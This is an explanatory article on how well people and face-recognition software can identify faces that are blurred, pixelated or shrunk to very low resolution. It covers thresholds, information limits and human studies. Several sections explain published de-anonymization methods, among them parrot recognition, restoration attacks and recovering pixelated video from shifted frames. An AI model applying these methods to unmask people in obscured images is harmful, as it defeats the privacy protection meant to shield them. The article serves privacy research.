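# Face recognition in very low-resolution images: people, machines and privacy

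## What does it mean to match a face in a very low-resolution image?

Face recognition software compares faces, either to decide whether two images show the same person or to find a person in a collection of labelled images. Phones and passport gates use it, and police forces use it to search for suspects. It works best on sharp, frontal photographs. Some images have far less detail, because the camera was a long way from the face or because somebody blurred the face before publishing the picture.

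Publishers have usually considered a very low-resolution face safe to show if nobody can recognise it. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) disputed that test in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*. They pointed out that blurring and similar techniques carry no defined privacy guarantee and are justified only informally, by viewers' failure to recognise what is hidden. They argued that humans may no longer be the "gold standard" for extracting information from images, since a trained model may match a face that no person could. Definitions in the field now consider machines as well as people. In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide identity in images, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) count a face as de-identified only if neither an automated recogniser nor a human observer can recognise the subject.

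Testing a claim that a machine can match a face in a very low-resolution image requires knowing how the image lost its detail, how much it lost, and what the machine must do for its answer to count as a match. Studies differ on the last point more than is apparent from their headline percentages.

### Shrinking, pixelating and blurring

Downsampling reduces the number of pixels in an image, which removes fine detail. The crudest method keeps, say, every tenth pixel and discards the rest, but most software averages neighbouring pixels first. OpenCV's *Image Filtering*, part of the documentation of a widely used image-processing library, describes a function that halves an image's width and height by replacing each pixel with a weighted average over a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, then dropping every other row and column. The centre pixel has a weight of 36/256 and each corner 1/256. Researchers often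 enlarge the small image again afterwards. In *Peepers & Pixels*, a study of how well people match small faces, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) did this to show a degraded face and a sharp one at the same size. Enlarging interpolates the missing pixels but restores none of the lost detail, so the dimensions of an image file can greatly overstate its resolution.

Pixelation, also called mosaicing, divides a region into square blocks and gives each block its average colour. For a block of n × n pixels with original values I(x, y), every pixel in the block takes the value

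P = (1/n²) × the sum of I(x, y) over the block.

Pixelating an image with blocks n pixels wide keeps it the same size on the screen, but McPherson and colleagues note that the number of distinct pixels falls by a factor of n². For example, a face of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. With blocks 16 pixels wide, the pixelated version is in effect a 14 × 14 image drawn with large squares. It has only 196 values, each made up of three numbers if the picture is in colour.

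Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that fall off along a bell curve. The weight of a neighbour i pixels across and j pixels down from the centre is

G(i, j) = (1 / 2πσ²) × exp(−(i² + j²) / 2σ²).

Here σ is the standard deviation, which sets the width of the bell. Software computes the weights only inside a square window, the kernel, whose side K is an odd number of pixels, and scales them to add up to one. With K = 3, i and j run from −1 to 1.

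A user who picks a large kernel and a small σ gets little extra blur, because the distant pixels have almost no weight. Many programs therefore derive σ from the kernel size. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, give the rule that both OpenCV and the machine-learning library PyTorch apply:

σ = 0.3 × ((K − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8.

OpenCV uses this formula when the user supplies no positive σ. For the kernel sizes that Zhai and colleagues call light and heavy blur, 37 and 81, it gives σ = 5.9 and σ = 12.5 pixels. A reply in the OpenCV forum thread *Sigma computation in getGaussianKernel* informally justifies the formula by saying that the kernel should reach about three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of a bell curve, with some adjustment for rounding.

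The effect of a blur kernel depends on the size of the face. A σ of 12.5 pixels is an eighth of the distance between the eyes if they are 100 pixels apart, and half of it if they are 25 pixels apart. Some tools do not reveal their settings. McPherson and colleagues described YouTube's face blurring as a simple on/off switch for the person uploading a video. Unlike the other two operations, blurring does not change the pixel count. A blurred 224 × 224 face still has 50,176 pixels, but neighbouring pixels are nearly alike.

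### How small is a small face?

The usual measure of face resolution is the interpupillary distance (IPD), the number of pixels between the centres of the eyes. Unlike the dimensions of the whole picture, it does not include the background. For portrait photographs, the international standard ISO/IEC 39794-5 of 2019 requires an IPD of at least 90 pixels, and an earlier standard from 2011 advised 120 or more, according to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022). For recognition from live cameras, Merino and colleagues cite guidance from a US forensic-science committee that systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and that 64 may suffice only in ideal conditions.

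Below that, Merino and colleagues follow a scale by Peng and colleagues, who put the border between high and low resolution at an IPD of 50 pixels, in line with two older biometric standards. The next boundary, 25 pixels, is the minimum in a European standard for closed-circuit television. The table illustrates the bands with a portrait of 400 × 480 pixels and an IPD of 101 pixels, the mean for the police photographs that Merino and colleagues used.

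| Band | IPD in pixels | The same portrait, shrunk to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Upper low resolution | 50 to 25 | 198 × 238 down to 99 × 119 |
| Moderately low resolution | 25 to 13 | 99 × 119 down to 51 × 62 |
| Very low resolution | under 13 | smaller than 51 × 62; about 20 × 24 at an IPD of 5 |

The last figure comes from multiplying each side by 5/101, or about one twentieth. This leaves 480 pixels for the whole portrait, including hair and background.

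Not everyone uses IPD, which makes studies hard to compare. *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* (2018), a survey, found no broadly accepted criterion for calling a face low-resolution. Many works treat a tight box of less than 32 × 32 pixels around the face as the point where accuracy begins to suffer. Others measure between the inner or outer corners of the eyes, which gives a different number from IPD. Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, use a much looser definition. They count any face region under 112 × 112 pixels, because that is the standard input size for recognition models, though they note that surveillance probes may be only 16 to 32 pixels across. These pixel counts are face widths, not distances between the eyes. In the portraits above, the IPD is about a quarter of the image width. It is a larger share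 of a tight crop, but a face 32 pixels wide still has an IPD well under 32 pixels.

Pixel counts also don't show how an image came to be small. A camera captures a native low-resolution image at that size, while software makes a synthetic one by shrinking a clear image. Native images also tend to have lens blur, sensor noise and compression damage, so two faces with the same IPD may not be equally hard to match. Most controlled experiments use synthetic images because shrinking a good photograph is easier than collecting both sharp and distant pictures of the same people.

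### From a picture to a score

A typical recognition model first detects the face and locates a few landmarks on it, often five. Software then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks fall in standard positions, a step called alignment. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026), a recognition benchmark built from videos of Brazilian politicians, describes a common configuration in which the aligned crop measures 112 × 112 pixels and a neural network turns it into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents the face. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones.

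To compare two faces, the system takes the cosine similarity of their embeddings a and b:

CS(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity compares two face embeddings, each a list of 512 numbers. It multiplies the corresponding numbers, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critique of face recognition, traces how the process discards information as it reduces a surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values to an aligned crop of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers and finally to a single score.

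The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. Merino and colleagues used a model trained with ArcFace, a widely used training method, and set the threshold at 0.356, so a pair that scored 0.36 counted as the same person and a pair that scored 0.35 counted as different people.

It is at least possible for a machine to match a face that looks like nobody in particular, because the procedure only needs the right person's score to be high enough. No one has to be able to make out an eye or a mouth. The same procedure can also give misleading results. The software enlarges a face 20 pixels wide to fill the same 112 × 112 frame as a sharp one, and the network then returns 512 numbers whether or not the picture contains anything useful. In the slides *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who works on face recognition at the US standards agency NIST, warns that an image of 32 × 24 pixels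 can score highly against a stranger.

### What counts as a match

Two images of the same person form a mated pair, and images of two different people form a non-mated pair. Every threshold produces two error rates. The false match rate is the share of non-mated pairs that the system wrongly accepts as the same person, and the false non-match rate is the share of mated pairs that it wrongly rejects. Merino and colleagues' threshold of 0.356 corresponds to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. According to Grother, the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy, so a bank and a police force could reasonably run the same model with different thresholds.

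A claim such as "the model matched 90% of the blurred faces" is therefore incomplete without the false match rate on similar images. Any model can accept every mated pair if its threshold is low enough, and a threshold's false match rate applies only to the kind of image it was measured on. If tiny images produce more high scores between strangers, as in Grother's example, a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000 for clear portraits will allow more for tiny images.

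Verification compares two images to decide whether they show the same person. Identification takes an image of an unknown person, called the probe, and looks for that person in a gallery of labelled images. The system scores the probe against every gallery image and ranks the results. Grother gives an example in which the best eight candidates score from 3.142 down to 0.016 (this system does not use a scale from −1 to 1). An investigator may ask for all eight and look through them. An automatic system with a threshold of 3.0 would return only the top candidate, or nobody if no candidate reached 3.0.

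Identification tests are either closed-set or open-set. In a closed-set test, the person in the probe is certain to be in the gallery. The usual measure is rank-1 accuracy, the share of probes for which the right person ranks first, and it requires no threshold. In an open-set test, the person may be absent, so the system must be able to report no match. It can fail by returning a wrong match or by missing someone who is in the gallery, and researchers report both error rates.

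Suppose a blurred probe scores 0.21 against the right person in a gallery of 40, and no more than 0.18 against anyone else. This counts as a success in a closed-set test, which picks the highest score, but as a miss in an open-set test with a threshold of 0.356. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would recover this person but would also accept many more strangers in other searches. A blind guess is also more likely to be right when the gallery is small. It succeeds 2.5% of the time among 40 people and 0.19% of the time among 530, the approximate sizes of the two face collections that McPherson and colleagues used.

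People can take most of these tests too. Merino and colleagues tested verification by showing participants one sharp and one degraded face and asking whether they were the same person, on a five-step scale from "No" to "Yes". Spotting a colleague in a blurred news photograph is closer to identification, where the gallery is everyone the viewer knows. A person who fails at one of these tasks may still manage the other, so a claim that no human could recognise a face should specify the task, as should a claim that a model matched it.

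### Three kinds of machine attempt

A machine can try to recognize an obscured face in different ways, and much of the disagreement over whether blurring works comes from confusing them. The simplest is to give the face to an unadapted model trained for ordinary clear faces, enlarging the image if necessary to the size the network expects. Luevano and colleagues call this a "direct feed". In parrot recognition, the operator trains the model on images obscured in the same way as the probe, or fills its gallery with them. A restoration attack generates a clear face from the obscured one and then runs recognition on the result.

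These attempts differ in what the attacker needs. Parrot recognition requires knowing the method of obscuring, or at least being able to reproduce it. McPherson and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the block size of a pixelated face. For YouTube's blur, they assumed only that the attacker could upload their own images and videos and train on the blurred results. With any of these approaches, a model can name a person only if it has been given labelled images of them. Zhai and colleagues therefore distinguish a closed-world attack, in which the attacker's database holds other photographs of the victim, from an open-world attack, in which it holds none. They argue that a restored face could still do harm in the open-world case, because friends or family might recognise the person.

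## How much of a person's identity survives blurring or shrinking?

Every one of these attempts draws on what the obscured image still contains and on what the attacker already knows about faces. A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what the image can contribute. In the plain form given in *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introductory text, processing data generally leaves less information than there was at the start, unless some additional source comes in. Let W be the person's identity, X the clear photograph, Y the blurred version, and Z anything that software makes from Y alone, such as an enlarged or sharpened copy. Then

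I(W; X) ≥ I(W; Y) ≥ I(W; Z).

The mutual information I(W; X) is the average number of bits by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about W. No sharpening filter can restore information about identity that the blur removed.

The inequality doesn't determine how much the blur removes. Averaging each block of 16 × 16 pixels destroys the differences within blocks but keeps the differences between them. The result still shows roughly where the hairline runs, how far apart the dark regions of the eyes are and how wide the jaw is.

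A picture can hold information about a person's identity that a viewer cannot use. Mutual information does not account for what an observer can do with the data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that depends on the observer's modelling power and, unlike mutual information, can grow through computation. Suppose software squeezes a portrait into four neighbouring shades of grey. The picture looks almost blank until stretching the contrast makes a face appear. The stretching adds no information to the file, but it makes the contents usable to a person. Merino and colleagues' report that people fell to chance at an interpupillary distance of about 10 pixels is therefore a finding about viewers, and it leaves open how much information the pixels still held.

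### Counting bits

*Privacy-Preserving Human Activity Recognition from Extreme Low Resolution* (Ryoo, Rothrock and colleagues, 2016) uses video of 16 × 12 pixels, in which a face covers at most 5 × 7 pixels. If each pixel is one of 256 shades of grey (8 bits), the image of the face contains at most 35 × 8 = 280 bits.

Picking one person from N equally likely people takes log₂ N bits, which is about 9 bits for 530 people and 33 for 8 billion. At 8 bits each, 35 grey pixels can hold 280 bits, about eight times the number needed to pick one person from everyone alive.

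Counting the bits in an image is only useful for ruling recognition out. Ryoo and colleagues note that faces in their videos often shrink to 2 × 2 pixels or even a single one. One grey pixel holds 8 bits, so it cannot separate 530 people reliably, and four pixels hold 32 bits, just short of the 33 needed to distinguish everyone in the world. A large count, such as 280 bits, proves very little, because it measures the capacity of the pixels, and most of that capacity goes to things other than identity.

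Neighbouring pixels are correlated. If one pixel of a cheek is bright, the next one probably is too, so it adds less than 8 bits. *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023) reports the same effect in iris recognition, where dependence between the 2,048 bits of the code reduces their total entropy to about 245 bits. Faces are less random than irises to begin with, since they share a standard layout and are usually close to symmetrical.

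Pose, lighting, expression and camera noise also change the same pixels that identity does. Youmaran and Adler (2008), in *Measuring Information Content in Biometric Features*, built this into their definition of biometric information, which is the decrease in uncertainty about who a person is after a set of measurements. They compute it as the relative entropy

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)) dx,

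where p is the distribution of one person's measurements and q is that of the whole population. The direction in which someone is facing varies about as much for one person as for everybody, so measuring it adds nothing. Their own illustration uses height and weight. If people spread evenly over 100 cm and 100 lb, and each measurement is uncertain by 5 units either way, there are 10 × 10 distinguishable outcomes, or 6.6 bits. Perfectly stable and exact measurements would give infinitely many. The variation between measurements of the same person therefore matters as much as the variation between people.

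There is no agreed figure for how many bits of identifying information a clear face carries. Youmaran and Adler estimated about 40, but from only 288 frontal photographs of 16 people, a small sample for a claim about populations. Two sets of features that gave 45.0 and 37.0 bits separately gave 55.6 together, because they largely overlapped. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) cites estimates from 2.6 to 55 bits, and *The theoretical limits of biometry* (2023) contrasts estimates of 46.9 and 12.62 bits. These works use different features and definitions.

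*On the Capacity of Face Representation* (2017) estimated upper bounds on how many people two recognition models of the time, FaceNet and SphereFace, could tell apart using their embeddings. For photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, the bounds were 27,000 and 84,000 people at a false match rate of 1%, or about 15 and 16 bits. These bounds apply only to those models, and better ones have come since, but they suggest how a face could lose a good part of its identifying information and still be distinguishable among a few hundred people, while a search among billions leaves little or no room for such a loss.

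Recognition results also allow a calculation in the other direction. McPherson and colleagues trained a model that named 57% of faces pixelated with 16-pixel blocks, among 530 celebrities. Fano's inequality, a standard result, gives the least information that any image must hold to permit an error rate e among N equally common people:

I ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. With N = 530 and e = 0.43, this is 9.05 − 0.99 − 3.89, or about 4.2 bits. At least that much survived the pixelation, though some of it may have come from hair or from habits of celebrity photography.

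How much identity survives also depends on which information is kept. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) compressed aligned face crops into files small enough for a barcode on an identity card. An uncompressed colour crop of 112 × 112 pixels takes 37,632 bytes. At 512 bytes, several common formats, including JPEG, failed on 28% to 98% of mated pairs (two images of the same person), at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. At the same size, a format they had trained to preserve identity failed on 1.8% of mated pairs from a collection of controlled portraits. Blurring, by contrast, discards fine detail whether or not it helps identify anyone. The comparison slightly favours the trained format, because its decoder has 18.7 million parameters, which store information about what faces look like outside the compressed file.

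### What a Gaussian blur leaves

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, which are stripes of light and dark that repeat a certain number of times across the picture. A Gaussian blur leaves each wave where it is and lowers its contrast. The fraction of contrast that remains is the transfer function

H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²),

where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. Take an image 256 pixels wide and a pattern of 8 cycles, so that f = 8/256 = 0.031. With the heavy blur that Zhai and colleagues used (K = 81, σ = 12.5), σf is 0.39. Squaring it and multiplying by 2π² gives 3.01, and exp(−3.01) is 0.049, so about 5% of the contrast remains. The table repeats this for other patterns and for their light blur (K = 37, σ = 5.9).

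| Cycles across 256 pixels | Width of one cycle | Contrast left, K = 37 | Contrast left, K = 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 pixels | 85% | 47% |
| 8 | 32 pixels | 51% | 5% |
| 16 | 16 pixels | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 32 | 8 pixels | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Doubling the frequency quadruples the exponent, which is why detail vanishes so abruptly. (For 16 cycles under the heavy blur, the formula gives about 6 millionths. Real software cuts off the tails of the bell curve at the edge of the kernel, which raises the figure to about 3 in 10,000.)

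If the face fills the picture, an image 16 pixels wide can show at most 8 cycles across the face, since each cycle needs a light pixel and a dark one. A heavy blur on a 256-pixel face leaves roughly the detail of a 16-pixel face, and the finest of that detail is very faint. On a face 512 pixels wide, the same blur kernel would keep 47% of the contrast at 8 cycles per face.

The formula never reduces a wave's contrast to zero, so with perfect arithmetic one could recover the original by dividing by H(f). But image files usually round brightness to whole grey levels from 0 to 255. After the heavy blur, a pattern of 8 cycles that originally swung 40 levels above and below its average still swings by 2 levels, which survives rounding. With 16 cycles, the same pattern swings by only about 0.01 of a level, and more than 99% of the pixels round to the value they would have had without the pattern.

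Blurring weakens noise already in the photograph along with the detail, so that noise does less harm than noise added after the blur, for example when someone films a screen. A disturbance of one or two grey levels can hide a 2-level variation at any single pixel, but software that combines hundreds of pixels may still detect it. Compression after the blur can do more damage. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, often by much more than one grey level. Zhai and colleagues found that compressing a blurred image hampered their restoration attack, but that adapting the attack largely made up for this.

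Youmaran and Adler tried to measure the loss directly by blurring their photographs at nine increasing levels and recalculating the biometric information each time. The loss grew and then levelled off, which they took as a sign that some features are unaffected by blur. The plateau may instead come from how they blurred the images. They give σ as 3 pixels and the window as n × n, and if only the window grew from level to level, the blur itself would have stopped increasing once n passed about 19.

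They also found a problem that affects any such measurement. When they compared one person's blurred images with a population of sharp ones, the measured information went up as quality went down, because the blur itself distinguished that person from the population. They had to blur the population's images as well.

### Inverting the blur or inferring the face

Inverting a blur means dividing each wave by the fraction of contrast it kept. At 8 cycles under the heavy blur, this multiplies both the surviving detail and the rounding error by 20. At 16 cycles the factor is in the thousands, and the result is almost entirely amplified error. Zhai and colleagues call a lossless inverse impossible in this practical sense.

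Inference guesses at the detail that the blur erased. Many clear faces would give the same blurred file because they differ only in that detail. Someone who knows what faces look like can discard most of the mathematically possible originals, which are not faces at all, and choose a likely one from the rest. The choice may be good, but its skin texture and eyelids come from other people's photographs. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, since the knowledge of faces is an additional source of information.

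An attacker with a list of candidates can skip the restoration and compare the blurred image with equally blurred photographs of the candidates, a method called parrot recognition. Suppose two people's faces differ by 20 grey levels in some pattern of 8 cycles. After the heavy blur they differ by one level, which a viewer would hardly notice but software can measure in a clean file. That difference helps only if two photographs of the same person differ by less, and a change of lighting can easily produce a larger difference. The right candidate may still come closest in a list of 40, but among millions, many strangers will come as close.

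### Why several frames hold more than one

A video can contain detail that is missing from each of its frames. When a camera moves slightly, the same pixel averages a slightly different patch of the scene. Ryoo and colleagues write the standard model as

Yₖ = Dₖ Hₖ Fₖ X + Vₖ,

where X is the detailed scene, Fₖ the motion in frame k, Hₖ the blur of the lens, Dₖ the reduction in resolution and Vₖ the noise. Each frame gives new equations about the same unknown X.

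*Getting the Face Behind the Squares* (Cavedon, Foschini and Vigna, 2011) describes an attack on pixelated video that combines information from several frames. It depends on the mosaic grid staying fixed to the video frame while the face moves beneath it. Take a row of four grey pixels, 100, 120, 90 and 111, under blocks two pixels wide. In one frame, the block averages are 110 and 100.5, and the second is rounded to 101. The picture then shifts by one pixel, so that a block covers the middle pair, whose average is 105. This gives three equations for four unknowns. If the first pixel moves outside the mosaic in another frame, its true value of 100 becomes visible and the rest can be calculated: 2 × 110 − 100 = 120, then 2 × 105 − 120 = 90, then 2 × 101 − 90 = 112. The last value is wrong by one because of the rounding.

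In a real picture, such errors pass from pixel to pixel with alternating signs. Cavedon and colleagues found that solving the equations directly gave a chessboard-like pattern, with most values outside the possible range. They instead searched for an image that reproduced the video to within half a grey level per block, while penalizing abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. This method assumes only that pictures are mostly smooth and uses no knowledge of faces.

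For blocks of g × g pixels, full recovery needs g² different offsets. In an artificial test, Cavedon and colleagues shifted one portrait to 100 positions under 10 × 10 blocks and recovered much of its detail from the resulting frames. The method still worked with half of the frames missing. The error grew in proportion to the width of the blocks, even though larger blocks came with more frames, because each rounded average covered more pixels.

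They also filmed a real face with a hand-held camera for 10 seconds, producing 300 frames, and pixelated it with 8 × 8 blocks. After dropping about 50 frames that fitted badly, including those in which the subject blinked, they judged the result clearly identifiable, but they did not test this on other viewers or with recognition software. The conditions were also narrow, since the person kept still and the camera moved sideways or up and down without zooming. If the mosaic had followed the face exactly, the block averages would have been nearly the same in every frame, and the extra frames would have added no new information.

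The network in *Neural Alignment for Face De-pixelization* (Shuvi, Fish and colleagues, 2020) aligns neighbouring video frames of a face pixelated to 16 × 16 and uses learned knowledge of faces to generate a 128 × 128 version. Similarity to the true identity rose sharply when the network used five frames instead of one. Beyond five, it rose only slowly and the pictures became blurrier. When the input was 8 × 8, the generated faces looked plausible but preserved identity less well. The similarity scores come from a face network that also guided the training, which probably inflates them.

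Movement reveals much less about a face under Gaussian blur. Shifting a face and then blurring it produces the same picture as blurring it and then shifting it, so every frame holds the same weakened detail. Extra frames help only by averaging out rounding errors and noise. If these are independent from frame to frame, averaging 100 frames reduces them tenfold. That can recover a pattern slightly too faint to see in one frame, but under the heavy blur, most detail finer than about 16 cycles per face still can't be recovered.

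## At what resolution do people stop recognising a face?

The resolution at which people stop recognising a face depends on whether they know the person. Viewers have seen a familiar face from many angles and in different lighting, so the picture only has to bring that person to mind. People judging whether two photographs show the same stranger have only the photographs to go on. Viewers can still name about half of famous faces at a width of 10 pixels, but when matching strangers they make many mistakes at 20 pixels and do little better than guess at 8.

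Psychologists usually report face width in pixels, not IPD. If the eyes are a little under half a face-width apart, a face 20 pixels wide has an IPD of about 9 pixels, and a face 8 pixels wide has an IPD of less than 4. Both are in the very low-resolution band, which covers IPDs under 13 pixels.

Remembering a picture is easier than recognising a person, and is a separate skill. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Searston, Thompson and colleagues (2019) showed 50 people 12 pictures at a time, then 12 more, and asked which of the second dozen had also appeared in the first. The pictures were paintings, birds and faces, at sizes from 128 × 128 pixels down to a single pixel. Averaged over the three kinds, people beat chance even with one-pixel pictures. They could have done this by remembering a colour, which isn't enough to identify anyone. A test of face recognition has to use a new photograph of the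 person, or someone the viewers already know.

### Faces the viewer knows

Harmon (1973), in *The Recognition of Faces*, looked for the coarsest portrait that people could still identify about half the time. A computer pixelated each photograph into 16 × 16 squares and rounded the brightness of each square to one of 8 or 16 shades of grey. Harmon showed 14 of these block portraits to 28 people, along with a list of 28 names that included the right ones. The viewers picked the right name 48% of the time, compared with about 3.5% for guessing. The faces covered an average of 108 of the 256 squares, as many as in a 9 × 12 grid.

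Viewers identified some faces 96% of the time and others only 10%. Harmon suspected that much of this difference came from where the grid fell, since one square may frame an eye while another cuts it in half. To test this, Harmon remade each portrait with the grid shifted half a square to the right, down, or both, and asked viewers who knew who was pictured to rank the four versions for likeness. The better viewers had identified a portrait in the first test, the higher it tended to rank among its four versions. With the best grid positions, accuracy rose to 95%. An editor who pixelates a news photograph places the grid without aligning it to the face, so 48% is the better guide to a single still picture. In a video, the face may move beneath the grid, so the grid will probably be well placed in some frames.

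With two colleagues, Harmon also tried smooth blur on portraits 256 pixels wide, replacing each pixel with the plain average of a square window around it. The viewers again chose from 28 names, all of people they knew. They got 84% right with a window 27 pixels wide, about 65% with 43 pixels and almost 60% with 51. A 51-pixel window cancels any pattern that repeats every 51 pixels, or about five times across the picture, so the eyes and mouth were gone. Viewers could still see the shape of the head, the set of the neck and shoulders, and a rough hairline. One sitter with a round, bald head was easy to pick out at any level of blur. These cues were enough for choosing among 28 familiar people, but they would help little in a crowd.

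Experiments with faces that viewers had learned in the laboratory suggest a sharper limit. *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* (Demanet, Dhont and colleagues, 2007) cites Bachmann (1991) as finding that 18 pixels in each direction were enough to recognise a face. *The effect of image pixelation on unfamiliar face matching* (Bindemann, Attard and colleagues, 2013) cites the same work as finding an abrupt drop in recognition at 15 pixels. In *Spatial Content and Spatial Quantisation Effects in Face Recognition*, Costen, Parker and Craw (1994) trained viewers on photographs of six faces, then showed them the faces for a tenth of a second at 11, 21 and 42 pixels across. Accuracy fell faster for pixelated faces than for smoothly blurred ones that had lost the same range of detail.

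Later filtering experiments suggest that people rely most on patterns of about 8 to 16 cycles across the face. A face 16 pixels wide can show at most 8 cycles, so a narrower one loses that whole band.

Famous people on television remain recognisable well below that limit. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity*, Lander, Bruce and Hill (2001) showed viewers short television clips of famous people, both moving and as stills, with the faces pixelated in one experiment and blurred in another. For pixelation, Demanet and colleagues report that viewers identified 78% of the famous people with 20 pixels across the face and 55% with 10. Even from badly degraded stills, they identified at least 35%. Moving faces were easier to recognise than still ones.

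Demanet and colleagues then ran their own test with still photographs, 90 of famous people and 90 of strangers who looked roughly similar. They pixelated each picture to 8, 14 or 20 pixels from ear to ear and showed it for three seconds to 36 people, who had to say who it was without a list of names. Afterwards the viewers saw the famous faces unpixelated, and the researchers dropped any that a viewer did not know. Overall, people identified 55.4% of the famous faces and mistook 7.8% of the strangers for somebody they knew.

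The second number matters, because a viewer who calls out names freely will get some right. A standard measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), takes both into account:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A value of 0 means that viewers cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart. The overall averages give 0.14 − (−1.42), or about 1.6. With only the face pixelated, d′ stayed above 1 even at 8 pixels, and viewers still named at least 45% of the famous people.

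*Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (Burton, Wilson and colleagues, 1999) used clips, each about four seconds long, of 20 lecturers entering or leaving a university psychology department. A cheap security camera inside the department, facing the main entrance, recorded them. Students watched clips of ten lecturers, then looked at good photographs of all 20 and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each had appeared. Twenty psychology students who had been taught by all the lecturers used the ends of the scale and made very few mistakes. Twenty students from other departments could barely distinguish the lecturers they had seen from those they had not.

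The comparison slightly favours the psychology students, because a student who recognised a lecturer in the clip needed only to remember a name, while anyone who did not had to remember an indistinct stranger. A second experiment removed the memory test. Twenty-five psychology students watched clips of ten lecturers and five visitors, some with the head, the body or the walk obscured, and named anyone they knew. They identified 73% of the lecturers and correctly rejected 92% of the visitors.

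Whether viewers know a person at all may matter more than how well they know them. According to a list of findings on human face recognition from the University of California, San Diego, tolerance for degraded images grows with familiarity. But *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017) reports no difference in how well masking hid celebrities and viewers' personal acquaintances. Among the acquaintances, closer familiarity did not predict better recognition. Even the strongest masking did not completely prevent recognition.

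### Strangers' faces

Matching strangers' faces is hard even with sharp photographs. Merino and colleagues collect several baselines for untrained people. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 people judged pairs of frontal, well-lit photographs and got 89.9% right. When both photographs showed the same person, they came from different cameras but a single session. In the Kent Face Matching Test, the photographs were taken an average of 8.8 months apart, and one of each pair had less controlled lighting and pose. Sixty people got 66% right, where guessing gives 50%.

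The survey *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* describes an experiment that compared portraits taken from 0.32 metres and 2.70 metres and printed at the same size. The difference in camera distance changed the facial proportions, which impaired matching for strangers but not for familiar people.

Bindemann and colleagues took the easier Glasgow pairs and pixelated one photograph in each, so that the face was 20, 14 or 8 pixels across at its widest point, and left the other sharp. Twenty students viewed the two photographs side by side for as long as they liked and decided whether both showed the same person.

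| Width of the degraded face | Mated pairs accepted | Non-mated pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 15% |
| 20 pixels | 66% | about 40% |
| 8 pixels | 48% | about 40% |

At 14 pixels, viewers again wrongly accepted about 40% of the pairs showing different people, and their score on pairs showing the same person was not reliably above chance. Performance fell most between the sharp photographs and 20 pixels, a size at which people still recognise faces they have learned. A 40% false match rate would be unacceptable in a recognition system, for which Merino and colleagues set the threshold at 1 in 10,000.

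Applying the d′ formula to these averages gives about 2.3 for sharp pairs, 0.7 at 20 pixels and 0.2 at 8. Demanet and colleagues' viewers still scored above 1 at 8 pixels with famous faces, although they had to name the faces from memory and had only three seconds to look. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but comparing two pictures side by side should be easier.

Even the 66% may be too high. Bindemann and colleagues ran three follow-up experiments, each with 20 new students. In two of them, accuracy on pairs showing the same person at 20 pixels was not reliably above chance when both faces were frontal and full size. Turning one face to profile lowered accuracy further, by about as much for pixelated pairs as for sharp ones. Merino and colleagues' viewers, who judged harder pairs, fell to chance when the pupils were 10 pixels apart, which is about the spacing in a 20-pixel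 face.

Compression also removes detail without changing the number of pixels. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Keval and Sasse, who showed 80 untrained people 64 pairs of images, each with one good photograph and one still from closed-circuit television. The video used 32, 52, 72 or 92 kilobits of data per second. Accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 18% as the video got worse.

### Hair, ears and outline

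An eye is about a fifth as wide as a face, so it spans about four pixels in a face 20 pixels wide and fewer than two in a face 8 pixels wide. The outline of the head and the boundary between hair and skin are much larger, so they remain visible at lower resolutions. In the worst footage, Keval and Sasse's participants said they found the inner features unclear, particularly on darker skin, and relied mainly on the outside of the face.

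In clear pictures, people recognise familiar faces mainly by the eyes, nose and mouth. Demanet and colleagues attribute this to hair changing from month to month, while these inner features are more stable. For strangers, earlier experiments found outer features, such as hair, at least as useful as inner ones. Low resolution therefore obscures the features viewers know best in a familiar face, so they have to rely on the outer features they use for strangers.

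Demanet and colleagues measured how much those clues contribute by pixelating either the face alone, the face and hair, or the whole head and shoulders. With 20 pixels across the face, the size of the pixelated area made no detectable difference. At 14 pixels, pixelating the shoulders and clothes as well as the head lowered recognition. At 8 pixels, pixelating the hair as well as the face lowered it sharply, and pixelating the clothes too lowered it further. Even then, the famous people were still recognisable to some extent.

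Hair probably explains much of the gap between the experiments on familiar faces. Bachmann's pictures showed only the face, without hair, beards or glasses, and recognition collapsed at about 15 pixels. Lander and colleagues showed the head and shoulders, and viewers named half of the people at 10 pixels.

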